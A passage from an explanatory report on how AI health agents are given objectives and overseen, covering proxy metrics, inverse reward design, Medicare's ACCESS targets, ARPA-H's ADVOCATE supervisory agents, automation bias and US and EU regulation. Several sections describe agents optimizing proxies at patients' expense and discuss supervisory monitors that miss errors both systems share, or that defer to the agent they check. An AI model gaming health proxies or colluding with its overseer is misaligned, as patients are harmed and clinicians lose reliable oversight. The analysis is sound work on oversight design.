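The penalty can also prevent an agent from doing much good. In a pandemic simulator, the agent achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on health directly, compared with 86% in the insulin simulator. Both results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they could see the true score in the simulator. A company would have to estimate r from patient records, and might overestimate it.

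A larger problem is that established care may itself be harmful. Before CAST, it often included drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, and in South Korea it included thyroid scans. An agent that stayed close to either practice would have repeated the mistake.

### Treat the stated objective as evidence

People who write an objective have certain situations in mind, and the objective may be wrong in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designers intended. For each possible intention w, the agent calculates:

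probability of w ∝ prior × exp(β × value of the tested behaviour under w) ÷ Z(w)

The tested behaviour is the behaviour the stated objective produces in the situations the designers considered. The number β reflects how good the designers are at writing objectives, and Z(w) corrects for intentions that would give almost any behaviour a high score. If two intentions fit the tested behaviour equally well, the agent has to consider both.

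The researchers tested this with a simulated robot on a grid. Its designer had considered only dirt, grass and a target, which were the only things on the map used for the design. The test map was 5% lava. A robot that followed the objective literally would often drive through the lava. A second robot inferred that an objective with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the first map. It then chose the route with the best worst-case result across the plausible objectives, and mostly avoided the lava.

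Suppose the designers of a health agent reward it for lowering resting heart rate, after testing on users with rates between 50 and 90. "Lower is always better" and "lower is better down to 50" fit those tests equally well. An agent that planned for the worst case would not push anyone's rate down to 35, because the second rule might be the correct one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Their method also works only if the objectives it considers include the true one or something close to it. The worst case depends on what the agent compares its options with. If it compares them with doing nothing, it will tend to do nothing when uncertain, even if a patient urgently needs treatment.

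One proposal is for the agent to ask its designers when it is unsure. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the software choose informative questions. A health agent could ask a doctor before acting on a reading unlike any in its tests.

The method assumes that the stated objective works well in the situations the designers considered. It would not have prevented the deaths in CAST, because the doctors' objective was wrong for the patients they had in mind.

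### Act only where trials support the action

The strictest rule lets the agent act only if randomized trials have shown that the action improves patient outcomes in similar people. The table applies all six objectives to three cases. Its entries are judgments, since nobody has run these agents.

| Objective | Drugs for extra heartbeats, before CAST | A1C below 6% in type 2 diabetes, before ACCORD | AF alerts for healthy 35-year-olds now |
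|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize a metric | Prescribe | Aim for it | Send |
| Keep it in a range | Prescribe | Avoid, if the range has a lower limit | Send |
| Outcomes minus harms | Probably prescribe | Unclear | Rarely send |
| Stay close to usual care | Prescribe | Avoid | Don't send |
| Uncertain objective | Prescribe | Avoid, if tests covered only higher levels | Ask a doctor |
| Require trial support | Don't prescribe | Avoid | Don't send |

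Only the requirement for trials would have kept patients off the drugs tested in CAST, but it also delays useful treatments. When Wilson and Jungner wrote in 1968, doctors did not know whether treating mildly raised blood pressure helped. An agent that waited for trials would have withheld this treatment, which later turned out to prevent strokes.

Wilson and Jungner nevertheless wanted the trials done early. They warned that once doctors routinely treat a mild condition, a trial that leaves some patients untreated will seem unethical, and nobody will find out whether the treatment works. A health agent could create this problem quickly by giving the same unproven advice to millions of people.

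The rule also needs a definition of "similar people". No trial will apply if the definition is too narrow, but if it is too broad, the agent might use SPRINT's blood pressure target with readings from a watch, although SPRINT used a cuff. The evidence required should also depend on the possible harm, so suggesting a walk should need much less evidence than prescribing a drug.

The closest thing to a test is probably mAFA-II, the trial of an app that helped doctors follow a treatment plan for atrial fibrillation. Its results were implausibly good, but an agent of this kind is at least feasible.

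Designers could combine these objectives. They could use trials to decide which actions the agent can take, the threshold to decide who gets them, and a range to decide how far each action should go. Penalizing departures from usual care would limit the harm if one of those decisions was wrong.

### What companies earn money from

A company can give its agent a sensible objective and still depend on subscriptions, which earn more the longer people keep using the product. But the best advice for a healthy user is often that nothing needs doing. If the company tests several versions of the agent and keeps the one with the most renewals, it is selecting for engagement even if nobody wrote that goal into the software.

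Selling further tests distorts decisions more directly. If a company earns $20 whenever an alert leads to a blood test, whether the alert is right or wrong, its own threshold for sending an alert is close to zero, while the patient's is 9% or more.

Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) warn in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that charging for each use of an AI tool encourages unnecessary screening. Paying for performance can also cause problems, because the performance may be financial. They cite allegations that screening tools added diagnoses to patients' records even when no care followed. They also cite an algorithm for reviewing insurance claims that was promised to save $3 for every $1 spent and could be adjusted to deny more care.

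Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, is now testing payment for health results. The agency that runs it, CMS, describes ACCESS in its *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* as a ten-year national test of technology-supported care for chronic conditions. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the terms from July 2026 through 2027.

For a patient with diabetes, a participating organization can receive up to $420 in the first year. Medicare covers 80% of this and withholds half of its share, or $168, until the year is over. The organization can earn the full amount if at least half of its patients meet every target that applies to them:

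| Measure | Target at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 130, or at least 15 lower |
| A1C, with diabetes | Below 7.5%, or at least 1 percentage point lower |
| LDL cholesterol, if high | Below 100 (70 with artery disease), or at least 30 lower |
| Weight | Body mass index below 30 without a gain of more than 5%, or a loss of at least 5% |

The blood pressure target has good support from trials, and the A1C target is close to the level that patients reached in the safer arm of ACCORD. The payment is the same for an A1C of 7.4% and one of 6.0%, so an agent has less reason to keep lowering A1C than if every drop earned money. But the targets have no lower limits. An agent might overshoot to be sure of meeting them, and a patient whose blood pressure was low enough to cause fainting would still count as a success. A patient could also meet the A1C target on insulin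 after stopping a drug that protects the heart.

Chance can help an organization reach the targets too. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure averages 138 and single readings vary with a standard deviation of 8. About one reading in six will be below 130. If an organization could take ten readings and submit the lowest, it would have an 82% chance of success without improving the patient's health. For conditions such as diabetes, an organization can report final results up to 90 days early, and later deterioration doesn't cancel the success. CMS does collect quarterly readings for audits, which might expose such selection.

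The program also keeps organizations from profiting from the drugs and laboratory tests they order, by requiring financially separate companies to bill for those. Patients who drop out stay in the calculation, so an organization gains nothing by losing its difficult cases. For depression, anxiety and chronic pain, the targets come from patients' own reports of symptoms and function, which are patient outcomes.

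ACCESS could still encourage overdiagnosis. CMS (2025) expects organizations to use AI diagnostics to find people who might benefit. Each person they find can bring in a payment, and someone with a blood pressure of 134 is much easier to get below 130 than someone at 170. Organizations can instead aim for a 15-point improvement, which helps the second patient, but an organization that wanted easy successes would look for more people like the first.

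### Whether patient outcomes are too slow to use

Strokes come too late for an agent to learn from them by trial and error, but the agent doesn't have to learn the effects of treatment from its own patients. The formula that Djulbegovic and colleagues use needs the patient's risk without treatment, the share of that risk the treatment removes, and the harm the treatment causes. Medical records can help estimate the risk without treatment, and randomized trials can supply the other two. Doctors already combine evidence this way when deciding who should take a blood thinner.

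This approach works only for treatments that have been through trials, and the agent wouldn't detect it if its own users responded differently than the trial participants did. Companies with millions of users could run some of the missing trials themselves. A trial that needed 73,000 people in each group would involve about 3% of the five million people whose data Google used for its insulin model. It might still take ten years, but falls, symptoms, missed work and hospital stays would show up much sooner than deaths.

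Fast metrics would still be useful for adjusting a treatment that trials support. An insulin pump, for example, has to respond to glucose within minutes. The slower outcomes can determine whether doctors should keep offering that treatment and to whom.

### When users want the number itself

A runner may enjoy raising their estimated VO2 max for its own sake, and a person with diabetes may accept slightly higher glucose in return for fewer interruptions. It would be paternalistic for an agent to ignore these preferences just because no trial has shown that acting on them lengthens life.

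*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* shows one way to include patients' goals in the objective. The researchers started with an insulin policy trained on the Magni formula, then used ratings from −1 to +1 of how well stretches of treatment matched a patient's goals. Formulas generated these ratings, so the experiment did not test whether real patients could express their goals this way.

Users' goals may also depend on what a device tells them. *Wellness Tech* describes a 2023 experiment in which people walked about 7,000 steps a day, but some people's watches displayed 40% fewer. After four weeks, those people felt worse, ate worse, and had higher blood pressure and heart rates than people who saw the true count. People whose watches displayed 40% too many steps did no better than those who saw the true count. An agent that set ambitious targets to motivate its users could therefore make some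 of them less healthy.

Before trying to improve a number, an agent could ask whether the user would want the improvement even if it didn't benefit their health. The runner might, but someone who asks for a better sleep score might not. Even the runner's goal doesn't justify every method. The agent could suggest interval training, but not a drug that raises only the estimate.

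## Which oversight arrangements would catch them

A well-chosen objective can still be wrong, so somebody has to check what a health agent does. ADVOCATE, the US government program to develop heart failure agents, will simultaneously test several ways of doing this. The program, funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), aims to produce the first AI agent authorized by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to manage heart disease.

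### How ADVOCATE will judge its agents

ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes an agent that a doctor prescribes to a patient. Between visits, the agent talks with the patient, reads medical records and wearable data such as heart rate, blood pressure and weight, and can change existing prescriptions by itself.

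ARPA-H has since chosen Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc to build such agents, and Stanford University to build a supervisory agent, a second AI system that checks the first. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in hospitals and clinics. The program has a budget of $62.7 million over four years.

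The agents first have to meet targets in tests with synthetic patients, then in tests with real or simulated ones. ARPA-H will drop some teams after each round and put the best agents into randomized trials against usual care.

| What ARPA-H measures | Target | Patient outcome or proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy | No worse than cardiologists | Proxy |
| Appropriate actions, appropriate triage | Above 95% | Proxy |
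| Serious error rate | Below 3% | Proxy |
| Adapting to patients' preferences | Above 95% of interactions | Proxy |
| Handling of records, speed, cost | For example, a reply within 1 second | Proxy |
| Supervisory agent's judgments of accuracy, uncertainty and risk | Above 95% or 97% | Proxy |
| Treatment adherence, staff time saved | Measured in the trials | Proxy |
| Emergency and urgent-care visits | Measured in the trials | Partly a patient outcome |
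| Hospital stays for heart disease | Measured in the trials | Patient outcome |
| Cardiovascular deaths, serious adverse events | Measured in the trials | Patient outcome |

The heart failure agents must meet 16 measures before the trials, none of which is a patient outcome. Using proxies is reasonable for software that has not yet treated anyone, and the Johns Hopkins evaluation should keep the teams from evaluating their own agents. But the teams must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of receiving their contracts, and in the original plan the randomized trials start only after that. Unless the FDA waits for the trials, it may have to base its decision mainly on comparisons of the agents with cardiologists.

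The trials will measure what matters, but the number of emergency visits is a weak measure on its own. An agent that wrongly reassured breathless patients would also reduce visits, so a fall is good only if deaths and hospital stays don't rise. Checking this takes a large trial. If 5% of patients died each year under usual care, researchers would need about 8,100 people in each group to detect a rise to 6% by the usual statistical standards.

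### Rules that block actions

In Updoc's design, a language model talks to the patient and proposes actions, and a rules system built by clinicians checks each action against approved protocols before it takes effect. If the model proposes doubling the dose of a drug that raises potassium in a patient whose potassium is already high, a rule can block the change regardless of the model's reasoning.

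Fixed rules are predictable, and engineers can test them thoroughly, which is one reason automated insulin delivery relies on them. But they reproduce any mistakes in the protocol they follow. In 1988, many protocols would have allowed encainide for extra heartbeats. Rules also depend on correct inputs. If the language model records that a patient feels fine when she has said she feels faint, a dose increase may pass every check.

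A rule that checks one dose at a time can also miss a steady bias, like the one in the simulated insulin experiment in *Correlated Proxies*. A limit on the total change over a month would be more likely to catch it.

### Clinician approval

The obvious safeguard is to have a doctor or nurse approve each decision. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic) recommends this for high-impact actions. ARPA-H's ADVOCATE program will keep it for some high-risk situations but aims to move beyond routine approval. The *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells applicants that "more automation is preferred", and according to *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* (Apadula), an amendment made automation a primary consideration in choosing teams.

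John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns. He is right that mistakes can be fatal, but requiring a physician's approval may not prevent them, because people tend to accept what a machine suggests (automation bias).

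In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%.

Explanations may not solve the problem. Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients described in short case reports. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did not clearly help. In both experiments, suggestions were wrong more often than a good agent's would be, but rarer errors may be even harder to notice.

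Doctors' review of alerts becomes less reliable as the number of alerts grows. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably unimportant, but doctors who dismiss most alerts may also dismiss one that matters. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made doctors about 30% less likely to accept a reminder.

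Dinc and Ardic suggest monitoring how often clinicians override an agent. A low rate could mean that the agent is good or that nobody is paying attention. A health system could find out which by occasionally inserting an error into the agent's output and counting how many reviewers catch it, as airports do with baggage screeners.

Approval also does little about overdiagnosis. The Korean doctors who removed small thyroid tumours had approved every operation.

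### Supervisory agents

A supervisory agent would review everything the first agent does and pass only the doubtful cases to a person. In ADVOCATE, it assesses the patient's condition, the risk of acting or not acting, and how uncertain the first agent's reasoning is, and it can stop the first agent and switch it to a safe mode. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the program, told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisory agent is the harder of the two systems to build.

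Stanford's version has three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. The first filters for outliers, the second applies rules, and the third is an AI auditor that researches the case and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. This saves computing power because most decisions are routine. But if only unusual cases reach the auditor, a common mistake, such as prescribing a popular but harmful drug, could pass as normal.

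Suppose 1,000 patients each have one treatment decision a week, and 3% of the decisions contain a serious error, which is ADVOCATE's limit if it applies to decisions. That makes 1,560 errors in 52,000 decisions a year. A supervisor that catches 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good decisions would miss 78 errors and send clinicians about 4,000 cases, 37% of them real errors. The clinicians would review 92% fewer decisions than if they had to approve every one, and they would see errors often enough to stay alert.

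This works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If the supervisor shares a fifth of the first agent's errors and never catches those, 374 get through instead of 78. ARPA-H requires separate development for this reason and warns of "AI sycophancy" between the agents. But its rules exclude teams that want to train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which an agent is built) from scratch, and both agents will draw on records from the same health systems. Both may therefore have learned bad habits from the same doctors.

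### Asking the patient

Chakraborty's Hermes, the software tested on one woman with migraine, checks an alert by asking about symptoms. It starts with a probability of migraine based on the sensor data. After each answer, it multiplies the odds by a number that reflects how much more common that answer is before a migraine than at other times. It sends the alert if the probability rises above 70% and discards it if the probability falls below 20%.

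One morning, the woman's low heart rate variability put the probability of a migraine at 45%. She reported no visual disturbances, which lowered it to 29%. Her sensitivity to light then raised it to 57%, and a throbbing pain in her left temple raised it to 84%. Hermes alerted her 1.7 hours before she recorded the start of a migraine, but she had already noticed the pain before the alert.

The first question was also poorly suited to her. Her diagnosis was migraine without aura, meaning without those visual disturbances, so her "no" should have counted for very little. Without that "no", Hermes would have reached 72% after the answer about light and alerted her more than an hour earlier.

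Hermes missed two of 18 migraines. In one case it asked its questions at bedtime, and in the other she had no symptoms until the migraine came on suddenly five hours later. This kind of check is poorly suited to silent conditions such as atrial fibrillation. It also would not prevent overdiagnosis, since someone can have real symptoms of a condition that would never have harmed them.

### Why correct steps can add up to harm

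Rules, clinicians, supervisory agents and Hermes all check one case at a time. Suppose a health system gives an agent to 10,000 people chosen at random, while another 10,000 receive usual care. Over five years, doctors diagnose a condition in 200 people in the agent group and 80 in the other. Every diagnosis is correct and every treatment follows the guidelines. Serious complications affect 5% of the people treated, or 10 people in the agent group and 4 in the other. In each group, 10 people die of the condition.

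An auditor could read all 200 files in the agent group without finding a mistake. The 120 extra diagnoses and 6 extra complications appear only when someone compares the groups, and even then nobody can tell which 120 people received the extra diagnoses.

Some of the extra diagnoses may have come early. To find out, the health system could switch off the agent and keep following both groups. If the gap of 120 diagnoses closes over the next few years, the agent only brought diagnoses forward. If a gap of 80 remains, about 80 people were overdiagnosed.

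The benefit is much harder to measure than the extra care. With 10 deaths in each group, the data would be compatible with anything from 58% fewer deaths to 140% more. Showing a 20% reduction in such a low death rate would take about 350,000 people per group. The increase in diagnoses would probably be clear within a year, so a health system could treat it as a warning and ask for evidence of benefit before expanding the program.

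Comparison groups in trials have exposed harm that was hard to see in individual patients. In DOT-HF, each clinic visit or hospital stay after an alarm may have seemed sensible, and the excess was visible only against the comparison group. In CAST, a doctor who saw one patient die suddenly after a heart attack had little reason to blame the drug.

### Shadow mode and randomized rollout

Kaiser Permanente plans to deploy ADVOCATE's agents across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, beginning in shadow mode, where an agent reads real patients' data and makes recommendations that nobody acts on. Shadow mode gives a reliable count of false alerts, as hiding the Hypotension Prediction Index from anaesthetists did. It can also show how many extra tests an agent would order, but not whether those tests would help, and when the agent disagrees with a doctor, either could be wrong.

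Kaiser will therefore also run randomized trials in ordinary care. In INFANT, the same staff cared for both groups, which assigning whole clinics rather than individual patients would prevent. A health system that eventually wants the agent in every clinic could randomize the order in which clinics get it and use those still waiting as the comparison group. But the comparison ends when the last clinic gets the agent, possibly before slow harms appear.

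ARPA-H wants agents that can improve during the trials in response to feedback, so a good result might apply to a version of the software that no longer exists. One remedy is to keep randomizing after approval, for example by having one in twenty new patients start six months later than the rest.

### Following downstream care

A registry that linked each alert to later visits, tests, treatments and complications would be cheaper than a trial and could cover every user. Researchers can already do part of this with insurance records. In 2019, Ishani Ganguli and colleagues studied Medicare patients having cataract surgery, a low-risk operation that some patients had a routine ECG before. The patients who had an ECG had an estimated 5 to 11 more follow-up tests, visits, treatments or new diagnoses per 100 people than similar patients who did not.

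A registry without a comparison group can show a surge in care but not whether the care was worthwhile. The surge is still useful information. Korea's cancer registry showed the rise in thyroid cancer years before most doctors changed their practice.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Forbidden drugs, doses and combinations | Harmful protocols, small biases within the limits |
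| Clinician approval | Actions that don't suit the patient | Errors the clinician shares or has no time to notice |
| Supervisory agent | Unusual or poorly supported actions | Errors that both systems make |
| Questions to the patient | False alarms about conditions people can feel | Silent conditions, overdiagnosis |
| Shadow mode | Excessive alerts, disagreements with doctors | Effects on patients |
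| Randomized rollout | Overall benefit or harm, including overdiagnosis | Rare or late effects, if the trial is small or short |
| Registry of downstream care | Surges in tests and treatment | Whether the extra care helped |

### US rules for wellness products

ADVOCATE's agents will need FDA authorization because they change treatment. Most consumer wearables face much lighter rules. The FDA's *General Wellness* (January 2026) covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. A watch that estimates blood pressure or heart rate variability without piercing the skin can qualify if its maker doesn't present it as a way to diagnose, treat or monitor a disease. The FDA does not intend to review such products before sale or to enforce the rules on reporting injuries and malfunctions.

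A wellness product may tell users to see a doctor, provided the message doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. At a public briefing on the policy, FDA staff gave an example for a high resting heart rate: "You should check with your doctor if this is an unexpected result." The product can send this alert at 100 beats a minute, the usual clinical threshold for a fast heart rate, as long as the alert doesn't mention that number. Readings that resemble clinical values need validation, but the FDA sets no specific requirements for it, and companies don't have to publish the results.

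Someone who gets a health alert that doesn't name a condition may book an appointment and have an ECG and blood tests with little idea of what they are being checked for. Apple's high blood pressure alert, which does name the condition, needed FDA clearance, and Apple published how many cases the alert detects. A company that sends a vaguer alert doesn't have to find out how often the alert is right.

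Glucose sensors don't qualify as wellness products because they pierce the skin. But software that gives lifestyle advice based on another company's sensor may qualify, including agents that coach healthy people to flatten their glucose curves.

The FDA drew this line after a dispute with WHOOP, which makes a fitness band. In July 2025 it warned the company for selling a blood pressure feature without authorization. The agency argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature Marketing*, 2025). WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

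The January guidance then allowed blood pressure estimates for wellness purposes. In June 2026 the FDA closed the case in a letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), citing the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling. The letter applies only to the modified feature and cites no evidence about what happened to users who saw the readings.

### Software that advises doctors, and generative AI

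US law exempts some software that advises health professionals. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), one condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA also said in January that it would tolerate software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", but it did not define that term. Given the evidence on automation bias, the chance to review a recommendation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

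The exemption rarely covers agents that read sensor data. To qualify, software must not analyse patterns or signals, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* quotes the FDA as including "continuous, near-continuous, or otherwise streaming measurement" among these. The exemption also doesn't cover software for patients, which is still subject to the agency's existing device policies, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). As a result, software that interprets a stream of heart rate data for a cardiologist will usually need FDA review, while an app that interprets the same stream for a healthy user may not, if it is limited to wellness.

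The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to rank devices by how independently they act and how serious an incorrect output would be. Both factors matter for an agent that changes heart drugs. But overdiagnosis starts with a correct output, so a ranking based on incorrect ones would miss it. The number of healthy people a device reaches would be a useful third factor.

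### European rules

The European Union also regulates health software largely by the maker's stated purpose. Its Medical Device Regulation does not cover software for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It belongs to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to class III if one could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent that adjusts heart failure drugs would probably fall into class IIb or III.

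The EU's AI Act adds requirements, including human oversight, for AI in devices that need such an assessment. Unusually, it names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of it. The Act set an August 2027 deadline for these devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay of up to a year. Neither law generally requires a randomized comparison of downstream care.

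### When oversight delays care

Usual care can also be dangerous. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* states that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist and that more than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease. If every dose change has to wait for a specialist's approval, patients in those counties may gain little from an agent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns that badly designed rules could delay access and discourage investment. Its members would profit from lighter rules, but delayed access can still harm patients.

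The STRONG-HF trial gives an idea of how much harm delaying a useful agent could do. The trial, published in 2022, followed 1,078 patients who had just been in hospital with acute heart failure. Half had their drugs raised to full doses within about two weeks of going home, with frequent visits and blood tests. Within six months, 15.2% of them had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% under usual care, a difference of 81 people per 1,000. If an agent achieved only a quarter of this benefit, a delay long enough for 100,000 such patients to miss out would lead to about 2,000 avoidable deaths or hospital stays.

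STRONG-HF is good evidence that the treatment helps, but it relied on clinicians who examined the patients, so nobody knows whether an agent would do as well. Overdiagnosis of heart failure is a minor concern because these patients already have a serious diagnosis. The strongest reason to oversee these agents closely is that a wrong dose can kill. Wellness alerts to healthy people face the lightest rules, although the case for speed is much weaker there because healthy people have less to gain and are more likely to get an unnecessary diagnosis.

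Randomized rollout need not delay anyone's care, because no health system can give an agent to all its heart failure patients on the first day and some will have to wait anyway. Choosing who goes first by lottery is at least as fair as starting with the best-equipped clinics, and it provides a comparison group at almost no extra cost.
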